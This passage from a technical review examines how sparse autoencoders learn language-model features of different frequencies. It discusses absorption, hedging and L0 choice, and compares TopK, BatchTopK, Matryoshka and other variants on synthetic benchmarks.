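Nobody can check recovery directly in a real model, so Peng and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If autoencoders of every size learn the most common features, many latents in a small autoencoder should have matches in all the larger ones. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, so frequencies here are shares of texts rather than tokens. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

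| Latents | k | Gemini latents matched at every larger size | Nemotron latents matched at every larger size | Gemini latents matched at the same size with a different seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 59% | 51% | 92% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 73% | 69% | 87% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 48% | 39% | 55% |

About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent autoencoder had a match in all five larger autoencoders. A second autoencoder of the same size, trained with a different seed, reproduced only 87% of the Gemini latents, and at 32,768 latents the figure was just over half. Much of the mismatch between sizes at 32,768 latents may therefore come from training randomness rather than the change in size.

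More common latents were more likely to have matches, as the recovery principle predicts. Peng and colleagues measured how common a latent was by the share of texts on which it fired more strongly than its autoencoder's median positive value. When they compared a latent that had matches at every larger size with one that didn't, the one with matches was more common 80% to 92% of the time at widths from 16,384 to 65,536. The relationship was weaker in the smallest autoencoders.

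*Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise consistency between training runs, also found that consistency depends on feature frequency in both synthetic data and language model activations.

These results support the idea that frequency affects what an autoencoder learns reliably. They don't show that the matched latents are true features, because two autoencoders could learn the same mixture of features that often occur together. They also don't show whether common latents are stable because they reduce the error more, as in the theorem, or because they receive more training examples.

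#### Concept frequency and dictionary size

In 2024, Anthropic reported earlier evidence from autoencoders for a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The rarer a concept was, the more latents an autoencoder generally needed before one represented it. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have its own latent was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents. For the largest autoencoder, which had 12 million live latents, that threshold would be slightly below one token in 12 million.

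We would expect this relationship if autoencoders learned features in order of frequency and the frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of 1. The N-th most common feature would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N, so doubling the number of live latents would halve the threshold. With the exponent of 0.5 in SynthSAEBench, halving the threshold would take four times as many latents. The Claude result is therefore indirect evidence for an exponent near 1, although the concepts it covers, which researchers could name and count in text, may not be typical features.

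### From frequency to density

Once a latent has learned a feature, its density may still differ from the feature's frequency. The relationship depends on the latent's precision and recall as a detector of the feature:

frequency = density × precision / recall

The share of samples on which a latent and a feature are both active equals the latent's density times its precision, and also the feature's frequency times the latent's recall. Missing some of the feature's appearances lowers the latent's density relative to the feature's frequency, and firing when the feature is absent raises it. Absorption mainly lowers recall, hedging can lower precision, and a wrong L0 affects the whole dictionary.

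#### Absorption lowers the parent's density

Suppose a parent feature is active on 25% of samples and a child on 5%, and the child fires only with its parent. Two accurate latents would have densities of 25% and 5%, for an average L0 of 0.30. The autoencoder can lower this by turning the child's latent towards the sum of the two directions, so that the parent's latent can stay inactive whenever the child is active. If both features always fire at the same strength, the reconstruction is just as good and the average L0 falls to 0.25. But the parent's latent now has a density of 20%, with perfect precision and a recall of 80%.

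The distortion grows when a parent has several children. If a parent fires on 10% of samples and each of four mutually exclusive children fires on 2%, complete absorption leaves the parent's latent active on only 2% of samples. All five latents then have the same density, although the parent feature is five times as common as each child.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption in Gemma Scope autoencoders, using features for the first letter of a word. It found more absorption in autoencoders with more latents and a lower L0. More latents should also help an autoencoder learn rare features, so they may make a histogram of feature frequencies more complete for rare features but less accurate for common ones.

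Peng and colleagues found a more complicated pattern in the Gemini embedding model. They chose the latent that best detected words starting with "a" in each autoencoder, then measured its recall on words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". Combining the four groups gives:

| Latents | k | Share of these words on which the "a" latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 37% |
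| 131,072 | 128 | 96% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents took over many of the "ab", "ap" and "as" words. If this group of words were typical, the density of the "a" latent would be less than half the feature's true frequency. The general latent returned in the largest autoencoder. This fits an extension of the recovery principle to parents and children, but k was also four times as large in that autoencoder. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller autoencoders the same k, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too low a k may be the main cause of such splitting, which could also help explain why *A is for Absorption* found more absorption at lower L0.

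#### Hedging can raise density

Hedging happens when an autoencoder has too few latents to represent correlated features separately. Chanin and colleagues studied it with one latent and two features, again with a parent active on 25% of samples and a child active on 5%. The latent learned mostly the parent, but its direction also contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent.

A short calculation shows why this mixture reduces the error. The parent fires alone on 20% of samples and with the child on 5%. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child completely and the average squared error is 0.05. If it tilts by an angle θ towards the child, it removes an error of

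0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

out of a total of 0.30. This is largest at about 13 degrees, where the remaining error is 0.038. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of the child's direction as of the parent's, close to what Chanin and colleagues found. The calculation ignores the learned offset.

The effect on density depends on how the features are related. In the table, feature A always fires on 25% of samples, and the latent mainly represents A:

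| Relationship | B fires when A is active | B fires when A is absent | Share of B in the latent | Density of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | None | 25% |
| B is a child of A | 20% | Never | Positive | 25% |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | Positive, unless the L1 penalty is strong | 25% to 32.5% |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | Negative | 22.5% to 25% |

The upper limit of 32.5% applies if the latent fires whenever either feature is active, which would give it a precision of 77% for A. The lower limit of 22.5% applies if the latent never fires when B is active. In the parent and child case, the latent's density matches the parent's frequency, but the histogram omits the child because it has no latent of its own.

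Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should move away from the new one's. They found such changes on Gemma 2 2B at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the changes were largest at widths of 4,096 and below. When they added a single latent to another autoencoder, the new latent learned to recognise CSS style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responded to the "rel" attribute, which web pages use to link to style sheets.

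This measurement shows how directions change but doesn't give a correction for density. Hedging is worst in narrow autoencoders and absorption is worst in wide ones, so widening an autoencoder may trade one distortion for the other.

#### A wrong L0 shifts the whole histogram

At a fixed width, an L0 that is too low necessarily makes the average density too low. *Sparse but Wrong* planted 50 correlated features with probabilities that fell steadily from 34.5% to 5% and averaged about 20%. It trained BatchTopK autoencoders with L0s of 5, 11 and 18, which correspond to average densities of 10%, 22% and 36%. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although the stated probabilities add up to only 9.9.

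An L0 of 5 therefore halves the average density, but it does not simply halve every latent's density. The autoencoder also learns different directions, because mixing correlated features lets it reconstruct more with fewer active latents. With L0 set to 5, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an autoencoder with the correct directions. Mixing affected every latent in the trained autoencoder, with the largest effect on those for the most common features. When L0 was too high, many latents were still correct.

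*Sparse but Wrong* argues that most autoencoders in common use have too low an L0. If so, their latents' densities are too low on average, and the densities of the most common latents are the least trustworthy. The paper proposes choosing the L0 at which the average similarity between latent directions is lowest, because latents that mix the same features resemble each other. In the toy data, this was the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B, latents were also best at detecting known properties of text at the L0 chosen this way. Correcting L0 late in training may not be enough. Toy autoencoders that started at an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 kept many wrong latents, while those that started at 20 recovered.

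### Reading a histogram back into frequencies

The latent densities in a language model's histogram probably span a wide range because the features themselves fire at different frequencies. If every feature fired on 0.6% of tokens, an autoencoder would have to split a feature into about 600 equal parts to produce latents with densities of 0.001%. To create a range of several orders of magnitude, it would have to split many features this finely and others hardly at all, which is a more complicated explanation than unequal frequencies.

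The exponent is much less certain. Suppose absorption cuts the densities of the most common latents to a fifth, as in the example with four children, but doesn't affect latents a hundred times further down the list. The fitted exponent would then be about 0.35 too low, so a measured exponent of 1.0 could correspond to a true exponent of 1.35. Splitting common features would also lower the fitted exponent. Correcting for either would move the estimate further from the 0.5 in SynthSAEBench. Merging and positive hedging can raise the fitted exponent by making common latents look too common.

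The rare end of the histogram is incomplete as well as distorted. If an autoencoder with 4,096 latents perfectly learned the most common features in SynthSAEBench, its lowest density on the linearly stretched curve would be about 0.4%, while the rarest planted feature has a base probability of 0.05%. The histogram would omit the other 12,288 features. A sharp drop in a language model's histogram can likewise mark the limit of what the autoencoder has learned rather than the rarest feature in the model.

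When researchers can label a property in text, such as a word's first letter, they can measure a latent's precision and recall and use them to correct its density. Doing this for properties across a wide range of frequencies would show whether the errors grow or shrink with frequency, and so how far to adjust the exponent. For unlabelled features, researchers would still have to assume that the latents make similar errors.

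## Which autoencoder variants do best under which frequency distribution?

Korznikov and colleagues came closest to a controlled test by training the same variants on two datasets that differ only in how often the features fire. TopK recovered the most features in both. Matryoshka ranked first in SynthSAEBench, which also has unequal frequencies. But the two studies differ in much more than frequency, so their different results do not show that the best variant depends on the frequency distribution.

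### Equal and log-uniform frequencies

Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. They gave each one 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number active. Their synthetic data had 32 features per dimension, while earlier synthetic tests typically had about two. The table shows how many features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

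| Variant | Recovery, constant probability | Recovery, log-uniform |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7% to 9% |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7% to 9% |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

The same variant scored best under every frequency distribution, although every variant's score changed. Unequal frequencies lowered the score of TopK, which missed most of the rare features, but slightly raised the scores of the other variants, which could at least learn some of the common ones.

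Almost all the features that the autoencoders recovered from the log-uniform data were among the most common. Matryoshka departed slightly from this pattern, finding more features of middling frequency and missing some of the most common ones. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other variants recovered 7% to 9%. If these were exactly the most common features, TopK's would account for nearly 99% of all firings and the other variants' for only 50% to 59%. TopK would then get an almost perfect score on a metric that weighted features by frequency.

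Explained variance barely reflected these differences in feature recovery. On the constant-probability data, the three failing variants explained about 67% of the variance. On the log-uniform data, all four variants explained about 71%, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others.

#### How much variance random directions explain

A rough calculation for the constant-probability data shows how an autoencoder can explain so much variance without finding the features. A readout along a feature's true direction averages about 1 when the feature is active, but the other active features add interference with a standard deviation of about 0.48. A typical sample has 3,180 inactive features, and interference alone pushes about 14 of their readouts above 1.25. Only about 7 of the 20 active features have readouts that high. If an autoencoder had exactly the right directions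 and kept its 20 largest values, about two thirds of those values would therefore belong to inactive features.

By the same calculation, this autoencoder would explain roughly 73% of the variance. One with 3,200 random directions would explain roughly 64%, because among so many directions, some always point fairly close to the activation. The failing variants explain 67%, which is closer to the random figure. Finding the true features improves reconstruction in these data, but only slightly.

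### Possible reasons for TopK's lead

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stronger inductive bias. TopK fixes the number of active latents on every sample, and they argue that this leaves training less room to find alternative solutions than the softer limits of the other variants do.

They did not test this explanation, and it has a weakness. The number of active features in their data varies from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5, so TopK's limit of 20 differs from the actual number in about nine samples out of ten. BatchTopK can give more latents to samples with more active features, so it should suit the data better.

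Poor optimisation may also explain BatchTopK's result. BatchTopK could use the weights that TopK found, and if the calculation above is right, it would reconstruct the data better with them than with the weights it learned. This suggests that BatchTopK's training got stuck or stopped too early, and that its selection rule does not prevent it from representing the true features.

In their appendices, Korznikov and colleagues list training settings only for their language model runs. They do not report what happens on the synthetic data with a different learning rate, training length or starting point. No published reply seems to have tested this either.

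Two experiments provide some indirect evidence for slow training. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, explained variance reached 0.82 after 10% of training, close to its final value of 0.86, but most decoder directions at that point were still near their random starting points. Liu found a similar gap in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using TopK autoencoders on a small transformer trained on an arithmetic task. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, while agreement between autoencoders trained from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Stopping when the loss levelled off would have made the autoencoders seem unable to learn consistent directions.

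### The SynthSAEBench ranking

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders on their benchmark. Each had 4,096 latents, and the benchmark has 16,384 features. They varied L0 from 15 to 45, training five autoencoders with different seeds at each value.

Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though it reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit explained the most variance but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored similarly on all three measures, and their F1 was nearly identical at L0s of 20 and 25.

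The F1 of 0.88 is an average over latents, so, like MCC, it ignores features that have no latent. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most common features. The classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.97, which shows that a linear encoder has the information it needs to detect these features.

#### Matching Pursuit and overlapping directions

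Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features' frequencies fixed. With fewer dimensions, the features' directions overlap more. As the overlap increased, most variants explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its MCC and F1 fell.

When directions overlap heavily, each step of Matching Pursuit can often find a latent that fits the rest of the activation well even though the corresponding feature is absent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting to superposition noise and suggest that it may help explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat.

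#### Changing frequency and strength

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of frequency by multiplying every feature's firing probability by the same factor and scaling the autoencoders' L0 to match. The ranking stayed broadly the same, with Matryoshka best on MCC and F1 and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction.

This experiment changes the overall sparsity of the data but not the shape of the frequency distribution. A factor of 0.5, for example, lowers the most common feature's base probability from 40% to 20% and the rarest feature's from 0.05% to 0.025%, so the most common feature is still 800 times as common as the rarest. The benchmark's software can also generate equal, linearly declining or uniformly random probabilities, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report rankings for these distributions.

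Varying feature strength had a larger effect. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the standard deviation of each feature's strength from 0.5 to as much as 10, MCC rose for every variant and F1 fell. At the high end of that range, the L1 autoencoder had the best MCC, which they could not explain.

The fall in F1 may be partly due to the benchmark setting negative strengths to zero. With a standard deviation of 10, about a third of all firings would have a strength of zero. By the paper's definitions, these still count as firings, although they add nothing to the activation. Even a perfect detector would miss them, so its F1 could not exceed about 0.8.

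### Varying the exponent

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the shape of the frequency distribution directly in *Beyond SAEs*. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 independent features in 768 dimensions and used Zipf exponents of 0 (every feature equally common), 0.5, 0.7 and 1. They kept the average L0 at 60 in all 16 combinations.

Six existing types of autoencoder, including L1, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit, all generally recovered the features well when there were few features and their frequencies were fairly equal. Recovery fell sharply as the number of features or the exponent of the frequency distribution increased.

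This shows that BatchTopK and Matryoshka do not always fail when features are equally common. Their failure in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment must depend on something else, such as the much larger number of features per dimension or the training settings.

Raising the exponent while keeping L0 fixed produces more dense features as well as more rare ones, and either could make recovery harder. With 3,072 features and an exponent of 0.5, the most common feature would fire on about 55% of samples. With an exponent of 1, a pure power law would require it to fire about seven times per sample. Since it can fire only once per sample, several of the most common features must be active on nearly every sample.

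#### L1 and TopK on equally common features

Choi and colleagues give detailed results for L1 and TopK at an exponent of 0. The table gives MCC, which they call DCS.

| Features | Firing probability | MCC, L1 | MCC, TopK | Explained variance, L1 | Explained variance, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 2.0% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| 6,144 | 1.0% | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 9,216 | 0.65% | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
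| 12,288 | 0.49% | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

L1 and TopK recovered the features equally well in the smallest dataset, but L1 did much better in the larger ones. L1 had a small advantage because its average L0 was between 63 and 87, while TopK used exactly 60 latents per sample. In the largest dataset, TopK had an MCC of 0.18, and random directions would score up to about 0.14, so TopK had learned almost nothing about the true features. It still explained more variance than L1 did.

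Features in the 9,216-feature dataset fire with nearly the same probability (0.65%) as those in Korznikov and colleagues' constant-probability data (0.625%). TopK recovered almost every feature in their data but almost none in the 9,216-feature dataset, even though the 9,216-feature dataset has far fewer features per dimension. Equal frequencies are therefore not enough for TopK to succeed.

The amount of training data may be part of the reason. Choi and colleagues always trained for five passes over a million samples, so adding features also gave the autoencoder fewer examples of each one. With 3,072 equally common features, each appears in about 20,000 of the samples, but with 12,288, each appears in only about 5,000. Choi and colleagues chose five passes to make insufficient training less likely, but Liu's results suggest that recovery can take far longer.

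#### Optimising each sample separately

Choi and colleagues also propose ConSDL, which replaces the trained encoder with a small optimisation problem. For each sample, it finds the latent values that best reconstruct the activation under an L1 penalty, then adjusts them without the penalty to undo the shrinkage the penalty caused. It then updates the dictionary. ConSDL recovered the features almost perfectly in all 16 datasets.

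O'Neill and colleagues had already found that optimising latent values separately for each sample improves recovery when the dictionary is fixed. Their work is mainly about how to compute latent values, so it does not rank the standard variants, with or without Zipf frequencies.

Optimising an autoencoder's latent values does not help if its dictionary is wrong. When Choi and colleagues did this for their trained L1 and TopK autoencoders, the ones with accurate dictionaries improved considerably. For example, the explained variance of the smallest L1 autoencoder rose from 0.66 to 0.89. But the TopK autoencoder with 12,288 latents had an inaccurate dictionary, and the correlation between its latent values and the true strengths stayed at 0.02.

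### Why the two rankings differ

The disagreement between Korznikov and colleagues and SynthSAEBench is mainly about Matryoshka. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so their results cannot contradict its lead. But Matryoshka beat BatchTopK and JumpReLU on the benchmark and did no better than they did on Korznikov and colleagues' own data. The two studies' main experiments differ in several ways:

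| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| Latents and features | 3,200 and 3,200 | 4,096 and 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 100 | 768 |
| Average cosine with the closest other feature | About 0.36 | About 0.15 |
| Typical feature strength, in standard deviations of interference | About 2 | 4 to 5 |
| Base probability of the rarest feature | 0.0003% (log-uniform data) | 0.05% |
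| Hierarchy | None | 128 trees |

The most useful evidence is in an appendix by Korznikov and colleagues, who trained their four variants on SynthSAEBench data with the same hyperparameters as before. They measured recovery by MMCS, the average cosine similarity between each direction and its closest match. Several directions can share the same match.

| Variant | MMCS, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
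|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

Matryoshka came last in these runs but first when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained it on the same benchmark. The features had the same frequencies, overlap and hierarchy in both cases, so differences in the data cannot explain the reversal, though such differences could still affect the rankings in other ways.

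#### Frequency, overlap and hierarchy

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, TopK did best both with and without a tail of rare features, so the length of the tail did not change which variant won. The very rare features in their log-uniform data should also have more effect on how many features an autoencoder finds than on whether Matryoshka beats BatchTopK. A full comparison on SynthSAEBench with equal feature frequencies would test the tail's effect more directly, but nobody seems to have published one.

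Overlap makes features much harder to detect in Korznikov and colleagues' data than in SynthSAEBench. In their constant-probability data, the best threshold on a readout along a feature's true direction would give an F1 of about 0.34, while the linear classifiers for SynthSAEBench averaged 0.97. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced SynthSAEBench to 256 dimensions, a typical feature's strength would have been about 2.6 standard deviations of interference, not far above the 2 in Korznikov and colleagues' data. This sweep over dimensions is a useful test of overlap, but it left out plain TopK, so it cannot show whether TopK gains an advantage when features overlap heavily.

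Hierarchy could favour Matryoshka, because its first latents tend to learn general features, which are active whenever any of their more specific children are. The settings in SynthSAEBench may help it further, since the first three levels of the trees contain 128, 512 and 2,048 features, exactly the sizes of the first three Matryoshka prefixes. Matryoshka also led on a version with two children per parent and deeper trees, so its lead does not depend on an exact match at every level. However, that version still had 128 roots, and no ablation removed the hierarchy altogether.

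#### Width, scoring and training

Korznikov and colleagues do not state the width of the autoencoders in their appendix. If MMCS were an average over all 16,384 features, an autoencoder with 4,096 latents could score only slightly above 0.5, by placing each latent between four features. TopK scored 0.83, so either the autoencoders were much wider than 4,096 latents or the average was over latents. If they were wider, the difference in width could have affected the ranking, because narrow autoencoders are more prone to hedging and Matryoshka may handle hedging better than BatchTopK does.

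The choice of score probably matters less. With either reading of MMCS, an autoencoder's MCC would be no higher than its MMCS if both used the same type of cosine, because MCC also requires one-to-one matches. Matryoshka's MMCS of 0.31 at k = 20 would then mean an MCC of at most 0.31.

The studies also trained their autoencoders differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU's starting threshold and other settings to perform well on synthetic data. For Matryoshka, they developed a new loss term to revive dead latents by training those in each prefix on that prefix's errors. This term improved Matryoshka's scores, especially at low L0, where many of its latents were dead. But low L0 alone can't explain Matryoshka's poor results in the other study, since it also came last there at k = 100.

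The explained variances in the appendix also suggest a training problem. At k = 20, BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance and TopK 90%. BatchTopK limits the average number of active latents, which is looser than TopK's limit on every sample, so a well-trained BatchTopK autoencoder should reconstruct the data about as well as TopK or better. TopK's lead of ten percentage points is hard to attribute to the selection rule, unless the fixed threshold that replaces BatchTopK's rule after training greatly reduced its L0.

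The data therefore can't fully explain Matryoshka's reversal, and the choice of score is unlikely to explain it. The existing evidence can't separate the effects of width and training. Running both studies' training recipes on both datasets at the same widths, with plain TopK included, would separate them.

### Recovering rare features

All the standard variants find common features more easily than rare ones, so the length of the distribution's tail limits how many features any of them recover. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to slower learning of rare features. With ordinary gradient descent, a latent's direction changes only on samples where the latent is active, so its average update is proportional to how often it fires. In SynthSAEBench, a latent for the most common feature would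 learn up to 800 times as fast as one for the rarest.

Their method, BeFOND, rescales the updates to compensate. For a rare feature, this roughly divides the update by the feature's firing probability, which cancels the effect of frequency. Vafaii and colleagues prove that rare and common features then learn at the same rate once the dictionary is close to the solution. Most autoencoder training already uses the Adam optimiser, which takes relatively larger steps for weights that rarely change, so the disadvantage of rare features in practice should be smaller than a factor of 800.

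BeFOND also replaces the encoder with an iterative calculation for each sample, in which latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the activation. Vafaii and colleagues compare this to working out why the grass is wet. Rain or a sprinkler could be the cause, but a wet roof makes rain more likely and the sprinkler less likely. They prove that when a feature's direction overlaps with another's, an encoder that reads each latent from a single projection of the activation generally cannot calculate the exact probability that the feature is present.

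On SynthSAEBench, BeFOND recovered directions more accurately than BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, with far fewer training samples. It also detected rare features with few misses or false alarms. Its advantage grew as the features overlapped more, whereas Matching Pursuit's MCC and F1 fell. Both methods process each sample in several steps, so the number of steps alone does not determine whether a method learns the true features.

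These results, along with ConSDL's near-perfect scores at every exponent, suggest that rare features can be recovered well even when the distribution has a long tail. But both methods' developers ran these comparisons themselves. Because the standard variants' scores differ so much between studies, independent tests could find a smaller advantage for these methods.

For Korznikov and colleagues' log-uniform data, the role of learning speed depends on how long they trained. If TopK recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the 43% it recovered would be those with a firing probability above about 0.09%. A feature at that threshold appears about 900 times in a million samples and 180,000 times in 200 million, the number Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used. If Korznikov and colleagues trained on only a million samples, longer training might raise TopK's recovery considerably. A shortage of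 examples would be a much less likely explanation for the missed features if they used 200 million.

### Results by frequency distribution

The table covers only the standard variants. The last two rows compare only L1 and TopK.

| Study | Frequency distribution | Best by recovery | Best by reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | Equal | TopK | No clear ranking, with the other three variants at about 0.67 |
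| Korznikov and colleagues | Log-uniform | TopK | All four about equal at 0.71 |
| Korznikov and colleagues, on SynthSAEBench data | Zipf-like, exponent 0.5 | TopK | TopK |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Zipf-like, exponent 0.5 | Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, all probabilities scaled down | Same shape, lower L0 | Matryoshka | Matching Pursuit |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, widely varying strengths | Zipf-like, exponent 0.5 | L1 (by MCC) | Matching Pursuit |
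| Choi and colleagues, 3,072 features | Equal | L1 and TopK about equal | TopK |
| Choi and colleagues, 12,288 features | Equal | L1 | TopK |

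## What happens when a variant is designed around a target firing frequency?

The standard selection rules don't set how often an individual latent fires. Several researchers have added rules that do, either to keep latents from firing too rarely or too often, or to give the whole dictionary a chosen distribution of firing frequencies. Each rule relies on an assumption about how often features fire, and few have been tested on data that violate it.

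### A floor for dead latents

The mildest assumption is that every latent should fire sometimes. Bricken and colleagues enforced it by resetting silent latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* instead adds an auxiliary loss to TopK training:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖², where e = x − x̂

Here e is the part of the activation that the live latents failed to reconstruct, and ê is a reconstruction of e from the dead latents with the largest raw values. The weight α is 1/32. A latent outside the top k gets no gradient from the first term, so a dead latent can improve only through the second. Together with a better starting point for the encoder, the second term left about 7% of latents dead in an autoencoder with 16 million latents. Without such measures, up to 90% can die.

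The floor comes from the definition of a dead latent as one that has not fired for 10 million tokens. In the log-uniform data of Korznikov and colleagues, a perfect latent for the rarest feature would fire about 32 times in 10 million samples, so the auxiliary loss would not affect it. Language models may contain much rarer features. Anthropic's largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for concepts that appear about once in 12 million tokens. A perfect latent for such a concept would have a 43% chance of being counted as dead, and the auxiliary loss would then train it to fit unrelated errors. None of the synthetic datasets has features rare enough to show this side effect.

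### A ceiling on dense latents

JumpReLU training penalises L0, which over a batch equals the sum of the latents' densities. One latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore costs as much as fifty that each fire on 1%. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith added a term that grows with the square of the density:

penalty = λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/p₀)

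Here pᵢ is the density of latent i, λ sets the overall strength, and p₀ is the density at which the new term equals the old one. If p₀ is 10%, the penalty on a latent with a density of 0.1% is only 1% larger than before, but the penalty on one with a density of 50% is six times as large. Replacing the 50% latent with five latents at 10% each would cut the penalty by two thirds.

The new term removed nearly all latents with firing frequencies above 10%, but made reconstruction modestly worse at the same L0. It also improved interpretability scores when each latent was weighted by how often it fires.

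Sun and colleagues object that penalising dense latents can remove real signals. A penalty leaves the dense subspace in the activations, so the autoencoder must either split it among rarer latents or leave it out of the reconstruction. We can't determine how much of the subspace was split and how much was left out from the modest loss in reconstruction or the better interpretability scores, since splitting alone could improve those scores.

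Synthetic data could help settle this, but there seems to be no published test. With p₀ at 0.1, the penalty for the most common feature in the log-uniform data would be only 1.6 times the ordinary penalty, so the new term should make little difference. In SynthSAEBench, the penalty for an accurate latent for the most common feature would be five times the ordinary penalty. If the autoencoder split that feature, we would know that the penalty had made the dictionary worse.

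### A quota for every latent

Ayonrinde's Feature Choice autoencoder constrains the whole distribution of firing frequencies. It limits how many tokens each latent can fire on, whereas TopK limits how many latents can fire on each token. In each batch, a latent keeps only its largest values, up to a quota, and the quotas follow the Zipf curve that Ayonrinde fitted to existing autoencoders. He also extended the auxiliary loss for dead latents to include those that fire less often than the curve predicts. His methods produced fewer dead latents than TopK and a lower reconstruction error at the same L0.

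He tested them on language model activations, where the true feature frequencies are unknown. The curve also came from the latents of earlier autoencoders, so any splitting or absorption in those latents would carry over into the new autoencoder's quotas.

Constant-probability data would be a severe test. Suppose we trained a Feature Choice autoencoder with 3,200 latents, an L0 of 20 and Ayonrinde's curve on Korznikov and colleagues' version of this data. Every feature fires on 0.625% of samples, but the first latent could fire on 42% of them and the last on only 0.1%. About 84% of the latents would have quotas below 0.625%, and the last would have to miss at least five sixths of its feature's appearances.

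Batch size also matters. With 32,768 latents, an L0 of 32 and a batch of 8,192 tokens, the curve gives the rarest latent a quota of about one token per batch. A feature that fires once in a million tokens appears in fewer than one batch in a hundred. In most other batches, the latent could fill its quota by firing on any token that produces a small positive value, so nearly all its firings would be false positives.

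### Group Bias Adaptation

In Group Bias Adaptation (GBA), groups of latents share a target density. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, divide the latents into equal groups, usually ten, with targets that fall by a constant ratio from one group to the next. A latent fires if its weighted input plus its bias is above zero. Gradient descent trains the weights, but only the following rule changes the biases:

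- If a latent's density is above its group's target, lower its bias slightly.
- If its density is below one in a million, raise its bias slightly.
- Keep every bias between −1 and 0.

The method does not adjust a latent whose firing frequency is between the floor and the target, so the target acts as a ceiling. The ceiling is soft, because a latent whose bias has reached the limit of −1 can still fire more often than the target. Chen and colleagues set this limit on purpose so that a few latents could learn features more common than the highest target, and they found several such latents.

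In the 2026 version of their paper, Chen, Sheen and colleagues describe adjusting the biases once every 50 batches of 512 samples. If they measure density over all 25,600 samples, the lowest possible value above zero is about 0.004%, so a latent's density falls below the floor of one in a million only if the latent never fired. A perfect latent for a feature with a frequency of 0.001%, which is above the floor, would not fire in 77% of these intervals, and its bias would rise each time.

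When the groups are equal in size and each ceiling is a constant ratio below the last, the ceilings are distributed roughly log-uniformly across latents. Chen and colleagues say this matches the long tail of feature frequencies in language. But when the targets run from 10% to 0.01%, four of the ten groups, or 40% of latents, have ceilings of 1% or more. On Ayonrinde's curve for 32,768 latents, only about 1% of latents fire that often.

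This mismatch probably does little harm, because most latents fire well below their ceilings. If 66,000 latents all fired at their targets, L0 would be about 1,200. Chen and colleagues' autoencoder of that width for Gemma 2 2B had an L0 of 309, so if it used the same targets, its average latent fired at about a quarter of its ceiling.

#### The resonance band

GBA rests on a finding that Chen and colleagues call neuron resonance. They trained autoencoders on synthetic data in which every feature had the same frequency f, and gave all latents the same target p. The autoencoders recovered the features only when p lay in a band above f. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their theory puts the band at

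f ≤ p ≤ min(√f, d × f)

where d is the number of dimensions. For a feature with a frequency of 0.01% in a space with 1,536 dimensions, the target could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. A latent with a lower ceiling can't fire on all of the feature's appearances. One with a much higher ceiling also fires on many samples without the feature, and these pull its direction away.

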